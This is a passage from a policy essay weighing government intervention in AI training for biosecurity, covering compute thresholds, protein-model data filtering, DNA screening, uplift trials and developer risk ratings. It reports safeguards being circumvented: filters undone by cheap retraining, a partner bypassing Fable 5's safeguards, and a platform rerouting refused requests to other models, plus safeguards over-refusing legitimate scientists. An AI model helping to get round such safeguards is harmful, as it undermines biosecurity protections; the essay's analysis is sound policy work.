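Stopping a run also prevents whatever good the model would have done. Work by Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* on 6 August 2026, produced 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, with genomes designed by AI. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the work could help develop new treatments. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that the most unusual design differed by about 7 per cent from any such virus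 known in nature, and that the designed viruses could outperform the best natural ones. He thought the result impressive and a little concerning. The ability to design a working genome is useful for treating infections as well as causing them.

More routine laboratory work benefits too. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 recipes for making a standard protein. According to the Hindustan Times article, the cost of the ingredients fell by about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. Guerra, who trained as a cancer researcher, said in the RAND podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she hopes such systems will lead to cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

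Delaying these benefits can lead to deaths. The hypothetical model in the earlier example added 1,000 expected deaths a year. If it also brought forward by six months a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, it would save 5,000 lives, equal to the deaths expected from five years of its added risk. Nobody can yet do this calculation with real figures. Moulange knows of PhD students who find AI transformative when an experiment goes wrong, but he knows of no thorough, regular survey of how much it helps biologists. Critics can fairly object if advocates of a halt count the deaths a model might cause but not the lives it might save. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the related complaint that AI's uses in protecting people from disease deserve at least as much attention as its threats.

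However, a benefit counts fully against a restriction only if the restriction would prevent it. Moulange identifies the model behind the bacterial viruses as Evo 2. Its developers had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so this benefit didn't depend on the most dangerous data. Vaccine research is harder to separate from such data, because vaccine designers have to understand the virus they want to protect people from.

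Safeguards on finished models also have drawbacks. Legitimate researchers most often complain that a chatbot refuses an ordinary question about a virus because it resembles one an attacker might ask. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the filters its members build may wrongly block many scientific queries. It adds that identity checks slow people down, can be fooled with stolen identities and may exclude honest users who need anonymity. Guerra would give legitimate scientists a higher tier of access to the most sensitive data, which would help those who can prove who they are.

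These complaints are reasonable, but they are about safeguards, which are the alternative to halting a run. Anyone who opposes a halt because they think safeguards can control the finished model has to accept that safeguards will sometimes refuse people with legitimate requests.

### What the size of a training run reveals

Officials who want to act before a model exists have to predict what it will be able to do. They usually base the prediction on the amount of computation used in training, because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. It didn't require them to get permission to train.

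The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may apply the same rules to a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough.

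Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show that computation now corresponds only loosely to ability. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score.

| Model | Released | Operations used in training | Score | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes |
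| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores far higher than GPT-4 but took just over a quarter of the computation to train. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. Epoch AI labels the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but even without those figures, the comparison shows a problem with the EU's threshold, which covers GPT-4, the weakest model in the table, but not Kimi K2.5, the second strongest.

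Biological design tools can be far smaller. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of a widely used protein model, ESM-2, with up to 3 billion parameters. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, the small units into which developers divide the data, and then by six. For the largest of these models, which processed about 315 billion tokens, this gives

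6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations.

That is about 6 per cent of the biological threshold in the 2023 order. Some biological models are much bigger. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, enough to cross that threshold. But the EU's presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so a tool that can only design proteins probably falls outside it at any size.

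Later improvements are even easier to make without reaching the thresholds. Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest model an ability they had deliberately kept out of it, using at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a four-thousandth of the biological threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A model can also become more useful without further training when someone connects it to better software or laboratory equipment.

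The critics are therefore right that size alone can't justify stopping a run. But officials can also ask about the data, which a developer chooses before training starts. NTI's *How to prevent AI-enabled bioterrorism* recommends that policymakers consider the amount and kind of data as well as computation. A small model trained on data about dangerous pathogens deserves more attention than a large one trained on plant proteins. Developers can also test unfinished versions, as Maiwald and colleagues did when they compared snapshots of their models during training. A size threshold works reasonably well as a reason to ask for this information, and asking is a much smaller imposition than ordering a halt.

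### Leaving out the dangerous data

Filtering the training data seems to offer a way to let a run continue safely. In language models, it has been harder to undo than safeguards added after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that filtering out text on dual-use biology (biology with both helpful and harmful applications) left general ability intact. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining. But Maiwald and colleagues calculate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filter for less than $100.

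In their own experiments, they trained protein models of five sizes, some on all the data and some without viral proteins, and compared how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. Filtering therefore did target the right ability, though unevenly. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and there was almost none for some others.

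Further training reversed the effect of filtering, however. It returned the models' average performance on viral proteins to normal at every size, and for the largest model this cost between $47 and $79 in computer time. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect much larger models better. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model, and they measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to make a weapon. Their cost figure also excludes the work of finding the right data, though most protein data are public.

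One of their results supports restricting the data itself. A filtered model did worse mainly on the virus families missing from its training data, and it couldn't easily fill that gap with what it had learned from other families. If governments controlled access to the most dangerous sequences, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, both developers and people who retrain published models might find it harder to give a model the corresponding abilities. This would do little about sequences that people have already copied.

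Filtering is still worthwhile for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where customers can't freely retrain it. But it weakens the argument that outsiders should leave the training stage alone, because a regulator who wants a filtered model has to require filtering before the run starts. Critics who recommend filtering have therefore accepted some intervention in training, and their objection is to stopping the run.

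### Screening, monitoring and surveillance

A pathogen design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and to do that most people would order synthetic DNA from a supplier. Many suppliers screen the sequence and the customer. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make this screening compulsory, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Suppliers would bear most of the cost, so the AI companies give up little by supporting the requirement.

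Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (October 2025) that DNA suppliers' screening software could not reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They deployed patches that greatly improved detection. They did the study on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would work. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that many of the proteins might be impossible to make, or too difficult to make in sufficient quantities. He still thought the risk was serious.

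The patches to screening software seem to have worked. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated programs on short fragments of AI-redesigned sequences. Two detected them reliably, exceeding US guidance, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other approaches because AI design tools will keep improving.

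Good software helps only if suppliers use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes large differences between suppliers' practices. It also warns that benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, can bypass a supplier's checks. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so an attacker refused by an American company could try a less careful one abroad.

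The United States has begun to close some of these gaps. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders and verify customers. Benchtop machines may run only jobs authorised by a verified screening system, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it leaves out laboratories, companies and individuals who use private money. Attackers are unlikely to be using federal grants, so the policy would probably not apply to them.

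NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier in the US market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers, without waiting for a treaty.

Developers can also monitor their users, as Anthropic did when it blocked suspicious accounts in September 2026. A careful attacker may avoid notice by making each request look harmless, and nobody can monitor people who run a published model on their own machines. Disease surveillance works whichever model the attacker used and also helps against natural outbreaks, but it can detect an attack only after people have fallen ill. Axios reports that RAND also counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack is less tempting if doctors can contain it quickly.

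These controls would be worth improving even if no AI company existed. They can now reduce the danger from a published model, but they aren't complete enough to make its release safe.

### The power to stop research

A government with the power to stop dangerous research can also stop research it dislikes. Customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks under the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The order ended on 30 June, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would begin to return the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), neither side explained what technical changes had persuaded the government to lift the order. The public therefore can't tell whether it fixed a serious weakness or achieved nothing.

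The government said a trusted partner had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon sells access to Claude but also develops its own AI models. Nothing suggests that Amazon reported the problem in bad faith, but rivals would clearly be tempted to do so under a rule that lets one company's report shut down another's product.

The order also came during a wider dispute. In March the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term officials generally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later paused the label, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). This doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment, but when a government is already fighting a company in court, outsiders have good reason to want more than the government's word that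 the company's product is dangerous.

Rules can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose a compulsory review before training costs $2 million. A company spending $1 billion on a run would hardly notice, while a university group with a $500,000 grant would have to abandon its run. Large companies can afford to help write the rules, too. Hopkins warns that even the much smaller DNA screening business is at risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

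These dangers are real but not unique to training. An official can also block a release for a bad reason, and the June order restricted models that were already finished. The best protection is to limit the power, for example by requiring officials to publish their criteria and letting a court review each order. A short delay to check a specific concern is much harder to abuse than a general power to stop large runs. It is also less wasteful than the halt on all more powerful models proposed in a 2023 open letter. NTI calls that halt heavy-handed and probably neither feasible nor desirable.

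### When waiting removes the last chance

The case for acting later assumes that there will be a later chance, and an open release can remove it. Let *d* be the chance that a model proves dangerous, *B* the benefit lost by stopping it, *H* the harm to expect if a dangerous model gets out, and *r* the chance that outsiders can still stop it once tests have revealed the danger. Stopping the run now costs *B*. Waiting for the tests costs, on average,

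*d* × [*r* × *B* + (1 − *r*) × *H*].

Suppose that *d* is 5 per cent and *H* is 100 times *B*. If outsiders are certain to be able to stop the model later, the expected loss from waiting is a twentieth of the loss from stopping now. If they have only an even chance, it is about two and a half times the loss from stopping now. The two choices are equally good when *r*, the chance that outsiders can stop the model later, is about 81 per cent. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that tests always reveal a danger, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

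For a model on well-guarded servers, *r* may be close to 1, since the company can withdraw the model at any time and a government can pressure it to do so. If a developer plans to publish the parameters as soon as training ends, *r* may be close to 0. Outsiders could still intervene between training and release, but only if they knew about the plan and could make the developer wait. Publication is so quick that both conditions would have to be met before the run finished.

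Theft can also remove the last chance to intervene. Adler (2025), *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, discusses Anthropic's security for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described measures that would stop many adversaries but not all. Few developers are likely to be better protected, and a university group may have hardly any protection. Developers usually save partly trained versions during training, so a thief doesn't have to wait for the finished model. Weak security is therefore a reason to intervene during training, though the obvious first demand is better security.

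One company's safeguards may delay wider access to its model's abilities by only months, because open-weight models could soon match them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The estimate measures general ability, not biology, and the delay varies by subject. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. *how far behind are open models*, a forum post, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the general delay nearly eight months.

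This gives outsiders a reason to act early against open developers, but a much weaker reason to stop the leading closed company. If a government halted only that company, the open developers would keep working, and nobody could recall their models after release. Tests of the leader's models can also give everyone else early warning. Adler treated the warning about Claude Opus 4 as a sign that other developers would soon have similar models. If a leading company finds that its newest model can seriously help an attacker, governments may have a few months to improve DNA screening and negotiate with the developers likely to publish the next such model. Some of those developers will be in other countries, where a domestic halt would not apply.

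The objection to intervening in training therefore applies to a company that keeps its model on secure servers, lets independent experts test its safeguards and can shut the model down if the safeguards fail. Stopping its training would sacrifice medical benefits for protection that outsiders could probably get later while giving up less.

The case against intervening is much weaker when a developer plans to publish a model with serious biological abilities, because its filters may cost less than $100 to undo and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The same is true when a developer can't protect the model from theft, whatever it intends to do with it. Even then, outsiders should first demand a review before publication or better security, and stop the run only if the developer refuses or can't comply in time. Many biological design tools come from people who routinely publish their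 work, so in their case intervention depends largely on whether the tool adds enough danger to justify any demand.

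## How much danger the models add

Premise 1 is that a model may materially help someone make a biological weapon. The most direct way to measure such help is to give some people the model, leave similar people with the tools they already had, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a real weapon, so researchers test people on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

### A laboratory trial with novices

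The largest trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters.

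The participants had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received training in safety and in using language models, but not in biology. The staff set goals, and the participants had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Three of the tasks made up the core series of steps. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

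Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models helped or hindered.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with the models, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about testing whether models refuse dangerous requests, also stresses that the high failure rate in both groups weakened the trial. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting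 a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Partial progress was more informative. Among the people with language models, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a novice with language models was 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as one without them. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that if the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies in that range.

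If 10 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 14 could with a language model, with an interval from 7 to 26. The models may therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances, had no effect or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues put the probability that the models helped at all at about 85 per cent. The estimate makes a tenfold effect very unlikely, at least for these people, tasks and models. But it deserves less trust than the main comparison, because the researchers added it after they knew that few people had finished.

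The trial may understate what a determined group could do today. The models are more than a year old, and 40 per cent of the participants with access to them never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was easier than real life in some ways. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into one continuous project.

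The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models and would welcome a reassuring result, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which made it hard to pick a convenient one afterwards.

### Newer trials and written tests

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newest trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), covered only planning. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used an unreleased version of the Beam model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Beam's developer concluded that neither gave novices material uplift.

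That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The group was small, and one participant's unusual result distorted the comparison, as the developer acknowledged. Everyone in the trial also had access to a model, so the comparison can show whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3, but not how much danger either one adds beyond what is already on the internet. Comparing the two models is still useful to a developer deciding whether to release Beam, because one more release adds less danger if people can already use something equally helpful.

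Novices have gained much more on tasks they can do entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. This figure measures correct answers and Hong's measures finished laboratory tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. The first studies found no clear benefit from language models. An OpenAI experiment with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

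Models score even better when they take tests on their own. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, often with a photograph. When Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. A year later Anthropic reported 56 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

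*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which use software to carry out work in many steps, on three tasks. One was to write code for laboratory robots, and the other two involved designing DNA. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three, though the agents did worse where the work called for original reasoning.

A model that scores well on these tests may still not help a novice much. The people who write them know the field, so they ask precise questions in the right vocabulary. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In Hong's trial, the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, the people with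 language models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Scores also depend on how examiners mark the answers. On one long virology exercise, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 out of 1, slightly below its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that left out small steps that would have earned credit, and did not think the newer model was less able.

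### The developers' own ratings

The companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, "High" for biological and chemical ability. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so and was using the rating as a precaution.

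Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, although it found this "difficult to say with full confidence". It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Experts who tried to misuse the model on Anthropic's behalf called it the strongest they had evaluated.

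The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists, three generalists and three plant disease specialists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to rule out luck, and nobody tested the plans on plants. But the result suggests that a biologist with Mythos 5 may be able to do without certain specialists.

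Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and because its strategic judgement was poor. The model tended to follow the user's plan, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. The company could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds. In September, it did the same for Mythos 5.1, which it found modestly more capable than Mythos 5 but limited by much the same weaknesses.

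Anthropic has used stronger language elsewhere. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use, "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning abilities that the person could not find anywhere else. The system card is much more cautious, and describes how hard it is to tell whether the same underlying model has reached CB-1. The stronger statement appeared in an explanation of why the safeguards were so strict, and the system card is the better guide to the evidence.

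Anthropic made these ratings itself, with some outside help. For Mythos 5, a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte looked for dangerous uses, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped build several tests, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied two more, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations. For Mythos 5.1, it gave outside organisations access to a near-final version to study other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no comparable independent review of the chemical and biological risks.

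*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which draws only on public evidence, agrees that the model had probably not reached CB-2 but criticizes how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The review also suggests that one automated test may have understated the model's ability, because the human competitors had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources. It calls for an outside body to examine the unpublished data and report on it, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports.

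A company gives a model a precautionary rating when it can no longer show that the model is safe without extra protection. The rating doesn't mean that the company has measured material uplift, so an advocate of intervention can't treat it as proof of premise 1. A critic of intervention can't rely on a company's finding that its model falls short of CB-2 either, because the company wants to sell the model. Companies also use these ratings in the risk assessments that California and the European Union require, which is another reason to have someone outside the company check the ratings.

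### Five cases from Anthropic's own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report behind the news of blocked accounts, covers what some people did with a model, whereas trials and ratings cover what people could do. It describes five cases of biological work without naming the people, institutions or countries.

The first case began when Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, someone used Opus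 5 to draft a complete application for poxvirus research, which took about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and their aims were mostly medical.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. All of them were working scientists, and research like theirs can lead to vaccines and painkillers as well as weapons. Several took steps to hide who they were, which looks suspicious, but a researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide that fact to use Claude at all. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports, which is harder to explain. That might indicate a weapons programme or a scientist protecting unpublished work, and outsiders can't investigate without the details that Anthropic withheld.

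The five cases are also a poor guide to how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of adversary countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases don't show much uplift either. The filters kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but scientists wrote them long before AI. In the last two cases, the filters allowed most of the work because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new molecules. The company says the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

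Anthropic wrote in its report that laboratory evaluations of models "provide evidence of capability" but can't demonstrate real use. CBS News mistakenly applied that sentence to the cases. The cases are evidence that scientists working for governments want these models for sensitive research and will get around restrictions to have them. They also show the limits of what one company can do. The operator of the platform in the first case was back within days of losing its accounts, and it sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse.

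### Designed viruses and specialised models

Like Pannu, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, distinguishes today's chatbots from specialised biological models. On this view, the specialised models are the greater concern, and a trial like Hong's offers reassurance only about chatbots.

The 16 AI-designed bacterial viruses from Stanford and the Arc Institute are the best evidence for taking specialised models seriously, but people still did much of the work. The researchers started from a small virus that biologists have studied for decades, trained the model further on related viruses, and then made and tested about 300 designs, of which roughly one in 20 worked. They could test so many because the viruses infect only bacteria. Someone trying to design a virus that infects humans would have no safe and simple way to find out which designs worked, and many such viruses have much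 longer genomes.

The project therefore supports Sandbrink's idea of a raised ceiling. It shows that a skilled team can now make something new with a specialised model, but not that an unskilled person could, or that the same method would work for a virus that infects people.

Dyno's two tests for Anthropic add to the evidence that the difference between chatbots and specialised models is shrinking. Both involved the kind of prediction and design that used to require a specialised tool. In one, Mythos 5 analysed unfamiliar RNA sequences and proposed better ones. Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5 designed better sequences than at least three-quarters of them, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. In the other test, several recent Claude models were more accurate than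 a basic use of ESM-2, the protein model that Maiwald and colleagues worked with, at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble.

Anthropic calls these abilities necessary but not sufficient for designing something dangerous. But a general model can also run a specialised model for users who don't know how to run it themselves, which would give more people access to both kinds of ability.

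### Whether skill and materials are still the barrier

Much of the disagreement about novices concerns tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state weapons programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's and argued that information and equipment were seldom enough. The work depended on skills that scientists pass on by working side by side, and it suffered when secrecy or bad management kept them apart. If she is right, a chatbot can give novices information, but they mainly lack practical skill.

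Hong's trial gives this side its best recent evidence. Nearly all the participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a good laboratory, eight weeks and some of the best models of the time. Anthropic's experts also found that Mythos 5 underestimated the combined effect of small laboratory failures. In a separate exercise, teams planning a biological attack on paper reported that the model helped least with obtaining materials and with production.

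Other results from the same trial point the other way. Growing human cells requires clean technique and a good eye, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the novices managed it with only the internet. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be much harder, and they think the result challenges the belief that such skills need a teacher.

One of the worst obstacles was assembling DNA, which depends heavily on information. Participants had to choose the right pieces and chemicals, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. This task is closer to the computer work in which Liu and colleagues found, a year later, that agents beat the median expert. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore produce more successes, even if AI had become no better at teaching manual skills. How many more is uncertain, because producing the virus afterwards was also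 very difficult.

Machines might eventually replace some of the manual work. Language models can already plan experiments and carry them out with laboratory robots, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. But a lone attacker might not have the money to buy robots, or a story believable enough to persuade a company to rent them out. People also still had to keep the automated laboratory running in OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks.

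Obtaining materials is a separate barrier, which governments can strengthen, for instance by extending the screening of DNA orders. No trial has measured how much AI helps people obtain materials, partly because Hong's participants were given everything they needed.

On balance, the evidence suggests that practical work was still a serious barrier for novices in 2025, but it doesn't show that the barrier is permanent. The forecasters who expected 27 per cent of the people with AI to succeed were badly wrong, so there is reason to distrust confident predictions about the next trial in either direction.

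### Novices, trained scientists and states

The same uplift can mean very different amounts of danger, depending on who receives it. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts a group makes in a year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and *u* the factor by which a model multiplies that chance. The model then adds

*n* × *s* × (*u* − 1)

successful attacks a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten novices a year make an attempt and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Even if a model multiplied that chance by 2.62, the top of Hong's interval, it would add about one attack in 6,200 years. Now suppose that a trained scientist makes an attempt only once in ten years but has a 1 in 20 chance. A model that raised this chance by just a fifth would add one attack in 1,000 years, about six times as much danger. A model might also tempt more people to try, which would increase *n*,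 and no trial can measure that.

Researchers have studied novices most thoroughly. Models help them a lot with tasks on a computer, but as of mid-2025 had helped them modestly, if at all, in a laboratory. Novices far outnumber everyone else, so a model that gave them a realistic chance of success would greatly increase the danger. No one knows whether any 2026 model comes close, and Anthropic's CB-1 rating reflects that uncertainty.

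Nobody has published a large controlled trial of how much models help trained scientists with work related to weapons. In Anthropic's exercise with attack plans, five teams, each including a biologist with a doctorate, reported moderate to high help from the model at most stages. However, the exercise had no comparison team working without the model, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Together with the exercise on crop disease, these results suggest that models help scientists work faster and give them some knowledge of neighbouring fields. This help may be worth more to scientists than to novices, because scientists already have the practical skills that novices lack.

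Very few scientists with the expertise to carry out a biological attack would want to, but one probably has, acting alone and without AI. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

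States need AI least because they can employ many researchers. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat organisation had thousands, most of whom, according to Anthropic, believed that their work was basic or defensive. A modern programme might use AI to work faster or to employ fewer people, which would leave fewer who could reveal it. States are also the most likely to obtain a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the parameters, though it has seen no sign that such states are making this a priority. There is almost no public evidence about how much a state programme would gain from AI, and a government that knew would have strong reason to keep it secret.

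Premise 1 is therefore plausible for novices, trained scientists and states, but for different reasons and with different consequences. If novices gain most, the greatest concern is a capable general model that anyone can download, and a company that keeps such a model behind good filters is much less of a threat. If trained scientists gain most, filters cannot easily separate an attacker's questions from those of a scientist working on a vaccine, so it matters more to know who is asking. If states gain most, the developer's security against theft matters more than its filters, and stopping a private company would do little about a government that can train its own model.

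## What governments can lawfully do to a developer

Force is hard to justify as necessary if a government could get the same protection from an inspection or a court order. Whether a government could do so depends on when the law lets officials act. Some laws apply while a model is still being trained, and others apply only when the developer releases it or after people have been hurt. Few of the laws in force in December 2026 clearly cover training.

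### Europe's new powers

The European Union has the strongest law of this kind. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but only the Commission may enforce these rules, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release and that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

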